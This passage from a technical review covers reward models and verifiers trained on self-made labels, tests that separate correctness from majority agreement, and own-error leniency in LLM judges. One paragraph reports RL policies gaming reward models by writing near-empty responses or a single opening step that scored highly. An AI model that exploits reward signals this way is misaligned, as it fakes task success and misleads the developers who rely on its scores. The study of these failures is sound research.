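Verdicts can also label single steps. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) collected 16 verdicts on each solution and labelled each step with the majority verdict. A step verdict has only two values, so the formula for $U$ applies except when there is a tie. Repeating the verdicts should remove chance errors but not errors on steps that the verifier usually misjudges.

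Their annotation of 788 steps fits this. The majority verdict agreed with the annotators on 89 percent of steps, compared with 76 percent for a single verdict. Much of the error in single verdicts was therefore due to chance. Most of the remaining disagreements are probably on steps where the verifier is consistently wrong or the annotators made a mistake.

Reward models trained on the majority verdicts from Qwen3-32B reached an F1 of 67.5 on *ProcessBench*, up from 63.9 with single verdicts. A different model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, wrote the solutions. When Qwen2.5 judged its own solutions, the scores were 65.1 with majority verdicts and 61.8 with single ones. These scores are better evidence that a generator's own verdicts can correlate with correctness, because no other model supplied the labels.

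Labels from the 32-billion-parameter verifier were slightly less useful when it also saw the reference answer (66.4). Rahman and colleagues think seeing the answer led the verifier to approve flawed steps in solutions with the right result and reject sound steps in those with the wrong one. Their annotation didn't test this explanation, and a difference of 1.1 points is small.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use a language model's probabilities instead of written verdicts. Let $j$ be the position of the first wrong step in a solution with $T$ steps, with $j=T+1$ if every step is correct. They insert a plus sign after each step before $j$ and a minus sign after step $j$, and compute

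$$S(j) = \sum_{t<j}\log p_t^{+} + \mathbf 1[j\le T]\,\log p_j^{-},$$

where $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities that the language model assigns to the two signs after step $t$. Suppose a solution has three steps, with plus probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5. Placing the first error at step 2 gives $\log(0.9\times0.8)=\log 0.72$. Placing it at step 1 gives $\log 0.1$, and the other two options give $\log 0.09$ each, so the score favours step 2.

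Gadetsky and colleagues score about 13 solutions together in one prompt, so that the marks on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. But if every solution has the same label, the pattern is easy to predict and the score can be high whatever the steps contain. They found this both when every solution was marked correct throughout and when every solution was marked wrong at step 1, so they added a penalty that applies once these two labels cover more than about three quarters of the batch. They then use reinforcement learning to train the reward model to choose error positions with high joint scores, with a bonus for not becoming certain too early.

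The method assumes that the language model can already judge steps reasonably well and can read many solutions at once. In the experiments, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct produced the training labels by scoring solutions from PRM800K without seeing the human labels. The same model was the reward model's base model and one of the generators whose solutions the reward model ranked in later selection tests. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 processors, compared with 4.25 hours for supervised training on the same data.

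| *ProcessBench* subset | Same model scoring each solution alone, F1 | Unsupervised process reward model, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.8 | 58.3 |
| MATH | 42.8 | 52.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.6 | 39.8 |

The average of about 48 is well above the judge's 37, but below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues reached by training a different base model on PRM800K's human labels. In best-of-8 selection, the unsupervised model scored 60.1 percent and an otherwise identical model trained on human labels scored 60.0. But selection is a weak test of the labels, since all ten reward models in the comparison scored between 60.0 and 60.8.

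The difference between the two reward models was clearer in reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged about 47 percent on three benchmarks after training with the unsupervised reward model, and 43 percent after training with reference answers. Policies trained against the human-labelled version learned to write almost empty responses, which it scored highly. But the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, trained against the unsupervised version, learned to write one correct opening step and stop, which scored as high as 0.99.

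To find the source of this difference, Gadetsky and colleagues trained another reward model by ordinary supervised learning on the unsupervised model's labels. The policy no longer wrote empty responses but put its whole solution into a single long step. They conclude that a reward model's weaknesses come mainly from the pattern of its labels, and much less from the training procedure.

### What the trained reward model estimates

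For a given question and solution, the expected cross-entropy loss is smallest when the score equals the probability that the label is 1. With vote labels, the ideal reward model therefore learns

$$r(x,y)=P\big(\text{ans}(y)=\hat a_m(x)\mid x,y\big),$$

the probability that this solution's answer wins the vote. Once the vote is stable, this matches correctness on every question with a correct majority and departs from it exactly on the wrong-majority questions. On question A, the ideal score is close to 1 for the wrong answer 12 and close to 0 for the correct answer 15. If the label is instead the share of samples that agree, the ideal scores are 0.6 and 0.3, the generator's own probabilities for the two answers. With labels from the generator's verdicts, the reward model learns how likely the generator is to accept the solution.

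A real reward model may not fully learn to predict the vote, because doing so on new questions requires recognising which mistakes the generator tends to repeat. Signs of sound reasoning may be easier to learn, and they predict the vote on most questions.

Suppose that 20 percent of training questions are like A and 80 percent are like B, that the reward model can only tell sound reasoning from unsound, and that reasoning is sound exactly when the answer is correct. If 90 percent of correct solutions and 32 percent of wrong ones have a positive vote label, the reward model scores them 0.90 and 0.32 respectively on every question. On question A it therefore gives 15 the highest score, contrary to its training labels. Wrong solutions score higher than correct ones only when more than about 56 percent of the questions are like A.

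Training still favors predicting the vote, because a model that predicts every vote has a loss of zero, while the limited model's average loss is 0.43. The votes may also be easier to predict for a reward model built from the generator, because it starts with the same knowledge and tendencies.

Some experiments with other self-made labels suggest that models can learn something close to correctness. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of true-or-false labels that maximises

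$$\alpha\sum_i \log P(z_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples}) - \text{number of contradictions}.$$

The first term is high when the language model can predict each label from the others. An example of a contradiction is two different answers to the same question that are both labelled true. A Llama model trained on these labels judged GSM8K solutions with 77.0 percent accuracy, compared with 78.1 percent after training on gold labels. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9 and 92.0 percent. Training on labels made by majority vote over ten GPT-4o verdicts gave 75.1 percent on GSM8K and 81.9 percent on TruthfulQA.

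To test whether bad labels simply had little effect on the models, Wen and colleagues also compared their own labels with gold labels randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. Their own labels worked much better, and they suspect that these labels fit the model's existing concept of correctness. But this test put the labelled examples in a prompt, which limits their number. With enough training data, random errors should be less harmful than systematic ones. If each label flips with probability $\varepsilon$, the ideal score becomes $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,r_*(x,y)$, which ranks solutions correctly whenever $\varepsilon<1/2$. More data doesn't average out the errors from a wrong majority in the same way.

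The labels also have to express a concept that already stands out to the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, their method did no better than guessing. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when something else stands out more than truth. They took pairs of GSM8K solutions, one correct and one wrong, and added an irrelevant feature to one of them at random, such as extra punctuation or a character in the prompt who agreed with it. Accuracy dropped most for the most noticeable features. Most methods sorted politicians' statements by political leaning, even when prompted to judge factual accuracy. No method was reliable across their tests.

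Given these results, the hopeful case depends on correctness being the most prominent pattern in the labels. But Canavan and colleagues worked with prompts and simple classifiers on a model's internal activations, and Wen and colleagues didn't use votes over final answers, so neither experiment shows whether a reward model trained on such votes would score 12 or 15 higher on question A. Testing this would require gold labels for the questions where the majority is wrong and a separate accuracy score on those questions.

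## Testing whether a verifier follows correctness or agreement

A developer who trained a verifier on self-made labels can still test it on gold labels. Testing needs far fewer labels than training, so developers can often collect a few hundred questions with reference answers even in fields where they couldn't collect a full training set.

### Separate results for right and wrong majorities

The developer draws, say, 32 samples per question and groups the questions by whether the majority answer matches the reference answer. The verifier then judges every sample, and the developer calculates the verifier's accuracy in each group. If training later changes the generator, the developer repeats the measurement.

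Suppose the majority is right on 80 percent of questions. On the other 20 percent, 65 percent of samples give the majority error, 20 percent give the correct answer and 15 percent give another error. A verifier that only detects agreement accepts a sample exactly when it matches the majority answer. On right-majority questions this is always the correct verdict. On wrong-majority questions the verifier accepts the majority error, rejects the correct answer, and is right only about the 15 percent of samples with another error. Its overall accuracy is

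$$0.8\times 1 + 0.2\times 0.15 = 0.83.$$

A verifier whose mistakes are random could have the same overall accuracy, and only the split distinguishes the two:

| | Agreement detector | Verifier with random mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all samples | 83% | 83% |
| Accuracy on right-majority questions | 100% | 83% |
| Accuracy on wrong-majority questions | 15% | 83% |
| Correct answers accepted on wrong-majority questions | 0% | 83% |
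| Majority errors accepted on wrong-majority questions | 100% | 17% |

The last two rows are needed because accuracy within a group can also mislead. Four in five samples on the wrong-majority questions are wrong, so a verifier that rejected everything would score 80 percent there. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports lopsided mistakes in real models. When they checked their own answers to questions about medical images, the odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times higher for incorrect answers than for correct ones. Showing that this leniency toward wrong answers is specific to a model's own errors would require scoring other models' errors too.

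Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, reports a split of this kind for a verifier trained on gold labels. The generator was a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, which Korman had trained with GRPO until it stopped improving. The verifier, a fine-tuned copy, scores a solution by how probable its reasoning is given the question and the proposed answer. Its training made the reasoning behind correct answers more probable than the reasoning behind wrong ones. Korman then compared ways of choosing among 32 samples on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four given numbers to reach a target. The comparison used only questions with both correct and incorrect samples.

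| Questions | Number | Verifier (%) | Majority vote (%) | Random sample (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, all | 472 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 63.8 |
| GSM8K, under half of samples correct | 141 | 38.3 | 19.3 | 21.7 |
| GSM8K, the rest | 331 | 92.7 | 99.7 | 84.8 |
| Countdown, all | 3,483 | 96.9 | 75.3 | 56.1 |
| Countdown, under half of samples correct | 1,387 | 92.9 | 38.8 | 19.6 |
| Countdown, the rest | 2,096 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 81.6 |

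On GSM8K the verifier and the vote answer about the same number of questions correctly, but they succeed on different ones. Compared with the vote, the verifier gets about 27 more right where correct samples are in the minority and about 23 fewer right elsewhere. This verifier clearly does more than detect agreement, although it still fails on most of the hard group. The result on Countdown is much better, perhaps partly because simple arithmetic shows whether an expression reaches the target.

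Korman's groups differ slightly from a split by whether the vote is correct. A correct answer can win the vote with fewer than half of the samples if the errors are scattered, which is why voting still gets 38.8 percent in the harder Countdown group. Splitting by whether the vote is correct gives a cleaner test, because following agreement is always a mistake in one of the groups.

The wrong-majority group is usually the smaller one, which limits the precision of the test. The invented example has 40 wrong majorities among 200 questions, so an acceptance rate near 50 percent would have a standard error of about 8 points even if each question supplied one independent result. Drawing more samples per question adds little precision, since samples with the same wrong answer tend to get the same verdict. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, account for this dependence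 by resampling whole questions, with all their results, when they estimate uncertainty.

The test also needs harder questions when the generator is strong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight samples per problem from Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode. On MATH-500, only 3.4 percent of problems, or about 17, had fewer than half their samples correct. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the share was 34 percent.

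The gold labels need checking as well. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, rule-based checkers in mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer but on average reject 7 to 14 percent of correct ones. Suppose a checker rejected the correct majority answer on 10 percent of the right-majority questions in the example. The wrong-majority group would grow from 20 to 28 percent of all questions, and 29 percent of the group would be mislabelled. A good verifier would appear to be accepting wrong answers on those mislabelled questions. The group is small enough to check by hand.

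### Best-of-N against majority voting

A second test uses the same samples to check whether best-of-N selection with the verifier beats plain majority voting. A perfect agreement detector gives its highest score to the majority answer, so it selects the same answer as the vote. In the example, both are right on 80 percent of questions.

The verifier with random mistakes does better. Suppose 80 percent of samples are correct on right-majority questions, N is large, and the verifier picks at random among the samples it accepts. It then returns a correct answer on about 95 percent of right-majority questions and 55 percent of wrong-majority ones, or 87 percent overall.

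Comparing a verifier with majority voting only works if N is large enough for the vote to be stable. With few samples, an agreement detector can beat the vote without tracking correctness, because it has learned which answer the generator usually gives. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the generator is right 70 percent of the time on four fifths of the questions and 30 percent of the time on the rest. A vote over five samples gets 70.2 percent of questions right. A perfect agreement detector choosing from the same five samples gets 79.9 percent, since it returns the generator's usual answer whenever that answer appears. With 33 samples, the gap shrinks to 79.5 versus 80.0 percent. Published comparisons often use only eight samples, so a small win over voting in them is weak evidence that the verifier follows correctness.

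Failing to beat the vote doesn't prove that a verifier follows agreement either. In the Qwen team's experiments, a reward model trained on human step labels lost to an eight-sample vote. A verifier may also fail to beat the vote because none of the samples is correct. Ma and Zhang took 16 samples per question from three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems. The vote was right in 78.4 percent of cases, and at least one sample was correct in 87.7 percent, so a perfect verifier would have gained at most 9.3 points. When the vote was wrong, the samples contained a correct answer only 43 percent of the time (interval 32 to 56 percent). Korman avoids this problem by using only questions with both correct and incorrect samples.

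A change in accuracy also combines two opposite effects. Ma and Zhang call it a rescue when a method replaces a wrong majority answer with a correct one, and a regression when it does the reverse. With $R$ rescues and $D$ regressions among $N$ cases, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta A = \frac{R-D}{N}.$$

In one experiment, the models wrote eight programs per question, and the programs' answer replaced the vote if enough of them agreed on it. Requiring five to agree produced 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases. Requiring six produced 2.59 rescues and no regressions. Accuracy rose by similar amounts, 2.15 and 2.59 points, but a user who wants to avoid spoiling correct answers would prefer the stricter rule. A pure agreement detector would produce almost no rescues or regressions on a stable vote, because it would rarely disagree with the vote.

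Many signals that a generator can produce about its own answers appear to follow agreement. Ma and Zhang drew eight more solutions from the same model and replaced the voted answer only if at least five agreed on a different one. This changed only 1 percent of the voted answers, and requiring seven changed none. In a separate test, the models judged each of their own five most frequent answers four times. Replacing the voted answer only when the model rejected it all four times and accepted one alternative all four times raised accuracy by just 0.1 points on each of two question sets.

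Althoubi weighted votes by confidence signals such as token probabilities, solution length and the model's own verdict. None of the 280 combinations of eight models, five benchmarks and seven weighting methods significantly beat plain voting. The weighted and plain votes gave the same result 98.5 percent of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right only 56.3 percent of the time. Some signals separated correct from incorrect answers well on their own, so a signal's ability to detect correct answers doesn't guarantee better selection.

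### Errors that the generator always repeats

A verifier can outperform majority voting by correcting errors where the vote was close, yet still miss errors on which all the generator's samples agree. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested these errors separately on science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5, which allows moderate variation, and counted the error as self-consistent only if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer.

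This definition is strict. The wrong answer 12 on question A has a probability of 0.6, so it would appear 15 times in a row in about one of every 2,000 attempts. An answer needs a probability of about 0.955 to have an even chance of meeting the definition.

Tan and colleagues counted errors for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their errors.

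They then compared how well several detectors separate correct answers from each kind of error, keeping the number of correct and wrong answers the same in both tests. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
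|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's own verdict | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the model's internal states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy groups ten samples by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups, so it measures only agreement. It is almost guaranteed to fail here because the errors are defined as ones that don't vary between samples. Its score probably falls below 0.5 because some correct answers do vary. The results for the model's verdict and the probe, a small classifier trained on gold labels, are more informative, because neither detector measures agreement directly, yet both lost more than 0.13.

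Developers can run a trained verifier through the same comparison. If it can tell correct answers from inconsistent errors but does no better than chance at telling them from self-consistent errors, it is very likely following agreement. A smaller drop in performance is harder to interpret. A generator may repeat an error because the error is plausible, and a plausible error would be difficult for any verifier.

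The last row of the table comes from what Tan and colleagues call a cross-model probe. A second language model reads the question and the first model's answer, and another small classifier predicts correctness from the second model's internal states. The final score is a weighted average of this classifier's score and the score from the first model's own probe, with the weight chosen on validation data. This takes one pass through the second model and no extra samples. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC on self-consistent SciQ errors was 0.825 with that model's own probe alone, 0.845 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama as the second model, and 0.879 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama. With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen as the second model it was 0.869, and the best weighting gave zero weight to the original model's probe.

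The method relies on different models repeating different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. Part of that difference is probably due to the Llama model's greater size, since it may have answered more of the questions correctly.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found more overlap on GPQA-Diamond. Of 15 questions that both OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong, the two chose the same wrong option on 10 (67 percent), compared with about 31 percent expected from chance and their general preferences among the options. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the count was 10 of 14. These figures are compatible with the 9.6 percent because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each question had three wrong options. They show that agreement between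 different companies' models can be a shared error. The samples are small, and Ding notes that some of the questions may have faulty answer keys.

Multiple-choice tests should also shuffle the options between samples, to keep out agreement that comes from an option's position. When at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's 50 samples agreed on a GPQA answer, the answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. Ding then reordered the options for 48 questions. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer across the different orders on only 35 percent of them, so some of its agreement depended on an option's position, not its content.

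Reasoning changes how many such errors a model makes and how concentrated they are. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, using the same weights. With reasoning on, the average share of problems with fewer than half of samples correct fell from 37 to 14 percent. But in all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match, typically by about 13 percentage points. A developer testing a verifier for a reasoning model should expect fewer wrong-majority questions and stronger agreement on those that remain.

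*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports a related pattern in medicine. Models that applied a concept more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after accounting for benchmark performance.

### Changing what the verifier reads

The last test changes the verifier's input to see what affects its scores. The small reward model that Xu and colleagues tested selected solutions almost as well without the question as when given it. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, had a best-of-16 accuracy of 67.2 percent without the question and 67.4 percent with it.

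The researchers also measured how much each change to the input shifted the scores of individual solutions, using 32 solutions per question on four mathematics benchmarks. Deleting the question generally shifted scores the least and best preserved the ranking of solutions. Deleting half of the steps shifted scores more, especially if it was the second half, and keeping only the final answer shifted them more still. Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones had a much larger effect than deleting the question, especially on GSM8K.

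One objection to testing a reward model by deleting the question is that the solution often reveals it. A typical solution to a word problem restates the given quantities and the goal, so a reader could reconstruct most of the problem from it. Deleting the question then removes little information, so a small change in score doesn't show that the reward model doesn't use the question.

The other alterations support this objection. Changing the numbers in a question usually makes the old solution incorrect, so a verifier that tracks correctness should change its score too. Giving the 7-billion-parameter reward model another problem's question lowered best-of-16 accuracy to 64.7 percent, which removed 2.7 of the 3.0 points gained by selection. A reward model that did not use the question would have been unaffected, so these reward models evidently compare the solution with the question when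 they have both.

A verifier can compare a solution with its question without checking that the solution is correct. A solution can use all the right numbers and still contain a subtle mistake, or it can misread the question and solve the misread version perfectly. Solutions that misread the question would make a better test than deleting the question, because their error is visible only from the question. A verifier that gives them equally high scores with and without the question is judging only their coherence.

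Xu and colleagues studied reward models generally and didn't compare training on gold labels with training on self-made ones, so their results don't show whether training on a generator's votes makes a reward model favor its usual answers. A similar alteration could test that. On question A, the developer would take a sound solution that ends in 15 and change only the final answer to 12. The altered solution is wrong and incoherent, so a verifier that follows correctness or coherence should lower its score. If the score rises, the verifier has learned to favor 12.

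## Whether verifiers are more lenient toward their own errors

A verifier may favor the wrong answer 12 even if it didn't learn to from its training labels. If the verifier is the generator itself, or shares its weights, it may make the same mistake when it works through question A. A generator's wrong answers are also the ones to which it assigns relatively high probability, so one would expect it to accept them more readily than another model's errors.

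The literature often uses "self-preference" for three different things. The first is own-error leniency, where a verifier accepts its own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. The second is self-preference in the narrow sense, where a model prefers its own text to equally good text from elsewhere. The third is a model choosing its own answers because they are better. For example, a judge that picks its own answer in 70 percent of comparisons is not biased if its answer is the better one in those same comparisons.

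### Separating leniency from permissiveness and difficulty

Suppose two models, P and Q, each judge both models' wrong answers. The invented figures below are the shares they accept.

| Verifier | P's wrong answers | Q's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 60% |
| Q | 50% | 30% |

P accepts its own errors 20 points more often than Q's, but Q also accepts P's errors 20 points more often than its own. Both gaps arise because P's errors are harder to spot. P is also the more permissive verifier. When every model both generates and verifies, the own-error effect is the average of the diagonal cells, where models verify their own errors, minus the average of the other cells. Here it is zero. If Q accepted 50 percent of its own errors instead of 30, the effect would be 10 points.

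The proper test therefore has every verifier judge the same stored answers from every generator, without telling it who wrote them. A regression then estimates the effect for each verifier $v$ and generator $g$ on dataset $d$:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})} = \alpha_v + \beta_g + \delta_d + \gamma_v\,\mathbf 1[v=g] + \text{question effects}.$$

Here $\alpha_v$ is the verifier's general permissiveness, $\beta_g$ is how easily the generator's errors pass, and $\gamma_v$ is the extra acceptance when a model judges its own error. The odds ratio $e^{\gamma_v}$ is 1 if there is no such effect. An odds ratio of 3 would raise a 50 percent acceptance rate to 75 percent.

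### Own errors on medical images

*Verification Mirage* uses this design for questions about medical images. Six small open models answered questions from five datasets, and all six then judged each of the 20,394 wrong answers, which gave 122,364 verdicts. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53.

This result could still reflect a general preference among verifiers for their own answers, right or wrong. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 600 correct and 600 wrong answers, balanced across generators and datasets. The last two columns of the table show how much more often each verifier accepted its own answers than other models' answers, after the same kind of adjustment.

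| Verifier | Odds ratio for own errors (95% interval) | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers (points) | Extra acceptance of own correct answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 (2.81–3.58) | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 (4.68–6.19) | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 (2.11–2.67) | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 (7.37–9.87) | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 (2.06–2.62) | 18.7 | 4.8 |
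| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 (3.63–5.25) | 18.1 | 8.1 |
| Average | | 17.6 | 10.5 |

On average, the extra acceptance was 7.1 points larger for wrong answers than for correct ones (interval 2.2 to 12.0). That is weaker evidence than the odds ratios suggest. Gemma contributes much of the difference, and without it the average falls to 3.3 points. Measured as an odds ratio, the difference was not significant for any single verifier after correction for multiple tests, and four of the six ratios were slightly below 1. So these models clearly accept their own wrong answers more often, but most of that leniency also extends to their correct ones.

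A verifier that answers the question again and accepts whatever matches would favor its own answers whether they are right or wrong, which would produce both columns. *Verification Mirage* reports another experiment that fits this explanation. The researchers had models retry 1,503 questions they had got wrong, without showing them their earlier answers. The new answer was correct in only 8.3 percent of cases and repeated the earlier error, or was compatible with it, in 75.7 percent. Hiding the earlier answer doesn't help much if the model would give it again. The researchers don't claim to have identified the cause, though, and verifiers may also favor answers written in a familiar style.

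Medical images may also be an unusually hard case. The models accepted about 71 percent of their own wrong answers about these images, but far fewer wrong answers about everyday images in a smaller comparison. Checking a diagnosis often means reading the image again, whereas checking the solution to an equation may only require substituting it back in.

### How much self-verification gains

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 language models on nine benchmarks, including logic puzzles, mathematics and factual questions. Each model judged its own solutions, solutions from other models in its family, and solutions from models in other families. The researchers measured the generation-verification gap, here the accuracy of the solutions a verifier accepted minus the accuracy of all solutions.

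Models gained the least from verifying their own solutions. Qwen3 models and the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, both trained for reasoning, gained almost nothing from this but a good deal from verifying other families' solutions. More accurate solvers were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family.

One explanation is that reasoning models have already checked their own solutions. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me verify" and found them in 96 percent of Qwen3's outputs and 73 percent of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1 to 2 percent of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 has usually checked its solution once already, so a second check by the same model is unlikely to catch the errors that remain.

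However, the comparison of gains is confounded by solver strength. A strong model that verifies its own solutions is judging a strong solver, while its cross-family average includes many weak solvers, which leave more room for improvement. A verifier that accepts 90 percent of correct solutions and 30 percent of wrong ones, whoever wrote them, would gain 6.4 points with a solver that is 90 percent accurate and 26.7 points with one that is 40 percent accurate. Part of the difference between self-verification and cross-family verification could therefore arise even if verifiers are no more lenient toward their own errors.

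Better evidence is that a model accepts another model's errors more often when the two write similar solutions. Lu and colleagues found this both within and across model families by converting the solutions of 12 models to numerical vectors and measuring how close the vectors were. Their comparison left out self-verification. Similarity isn't necessarily the cause, since a capable solver's errors may be harder to spot, and capable models may write similar solutions.

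### Frontier models judging their own proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the crossed comparison on harder problems. Three leading models of 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote 200 solutions to recent Olympiad problems, and mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient justification or depended on an earlier mistake. Each model then judged its own steps and those of the other two.

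Gemini caught fewer errors in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions. Pandit and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that models struggle to correct themselves, but Gemini's errors may have been the hardest to find. GPT-5 also caught the fewest errors in Gemini's solutions, as Q did with P's in the invented table. All three models, including Claude itself, caught a larger share of Claude's errors than of any other model's.

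*Hard2Verify* gives some sign that verifiers accept correct steps more readily when the steps are their own. Gemini accepted 92.9 percent of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85.1 percent of those in GPT-5's. GPT-5 also accepted its own correct steps most often, though its rates varied less. With three models and no regression, the paper can't show whether any of them was lenient toward its own errors.

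A verifier's general ability made a larger difference than whether it was judging its own work. Weak verifiers accepted nearly every step, and they would still do so if they judged only other models' work. GPT-5's accuracies on correct and incorrect steps averaged 86.5 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 70.6 percent. A developer who replaced GPT-5's self-checks with checks by a much weaker model would probably miss more errors.

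### A second reviewer

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a second review should come from the same model or a different one. According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. GPT-5.4, two Gemini models and fresh sessions of Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed them.

One review by the original model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7 percent), while two reviews by the original model found 64 (42.7 percent). The mixed pair may have found more because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, rather than because it is a different model. On the 29 pieces with complete data, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

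The same-model baseline is also less reliable than it looks. Song had no raw outputs for those reviews. The program that matched findings to planted errors used Korean descriptions of the errors, but 20 of the 30 same-model reviews in the main comparison were in English, so it may have missed some correct findings. Planted errors also differ from natural ones, which come from the model's own faulty knowledge or reasoning. A model could easily catch planted errors in a fresh session and still miss natural ones.

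The benefit also varied by material. The original model did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on code and much worse on tutorials. A developer who can run two reviews could reasonably use two capable models, but Song's results don't show that the benefit comes from the difference between the models.

### Do reward models prefer their base model's text?

All of these verifiers were prompted language models. Malik and colleagues looked for a similar preference in trained reward models, which developers usually build by adding a scoring layer to an existing language model and training it further. They collected responses from eight models to 977 prompts and scored them with reward models built from Tulu, Llama and Qwen models. They then compared the responses' ranks, because scores from different reward models aren't on the same scale.

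Each group of reward models ranked responses from its own base model, or from close relatives of that model, slightly higher than the other groups did. All groups ranked the same responses, so differences in their quality can't explain this bias. The training data alone can't explain it either, because the bias remained when Malik and colleagues separated the reward models by training data. Training on preference data collected for Tulu, which included Tulu's own responses, further increased the bias toward Tulu.

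The lean is small, and because the prompts had no correctness labels, it shows a preference for familiar text but not for familiar errors. A shared origin also has advantages. In reinforcement learning experiments by Malik and colleagues, Tulu-based reward models trained on matching prompts raised a Tulu policy's average score from 54.1 to about 60, while those built from Llama 3.1 Instruct raised it to at most 56.4. Tulu and Llama Instruct come from the same pretrained model, so a moderate difference in later training was enough to affect the policy's score.

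### Evidence against a general self-preference

Several results suggest that models don't generally favor their own writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five language models chose between human and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same five models had written the descriptions, so the data form a table like the one for P and Q. Models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than predicted from each writer's general appeal and each judge's habits (interval −0.8 to 4.6). The analysis had a 97 percent chance of detecting a 5-point effect.

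All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones at least 77 percent of the time, while people chose them 36 percent of the time. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may differ.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 judges on pairs of responses of nearly equal quality. Two other language models scored every response out of 10, and a pair qualified if the scores differed by at most 0.25. To remove general style preferences, Yang and colleagues subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that didn't involve the judge's own responses. According to Żatuchin, eight judges favored their own responses and nine disfavored them. The quality matching is approximate, since it agreed with human groupings about 80 percent of the time on deliberately difficult cases, but random errors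 wouldn't explain why so many judges disfavored their own responses.

Some self-preference is also justified. Żatuchin cites Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), who found that on tasks with checkable answers, strong judges preferred their own answers mostly because those answers were right. The remaining cases can still be harmful, since a model that is usually right can be too confident when it is wrong.

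These results are compatible with the medical study because the two measure different things. Every writer of the product descriptions worked from the same facts, so a judge's own description was unlikely to match the judge's existing answers better than the others did. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024), which Żatuchin also reanalysed, models answered questions using one retrieved passage and one written by a model. The preference for a model's own passage was about 15 points, with an interval from almost zero to 30. A passage that a model writes to answer a question mostly repeats the answer it would give without the passage. Across these experiments, agreement with the model's existing answers seems to explain the preference better than writing style does.

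### A reward model that shares its generator's weights

None of these experiments tested whether a reward model built from its generator and trained on self-made labels is more lenient toward that generator's errors. The closest evidence comes from the medical study, which used the same model as generator and verifier. It suggests that such a reward model would start out inclined to accept the generator's mistakes. Training on gold labels can counteract this inclination, as it did for Korman's verifier. That verifier was a fine-tuned copy of its generator, yet it beat majority voting on questions where most samples were wrong. Self-made labels can't correct the inclination on questions where the labels contain the same mistakes.

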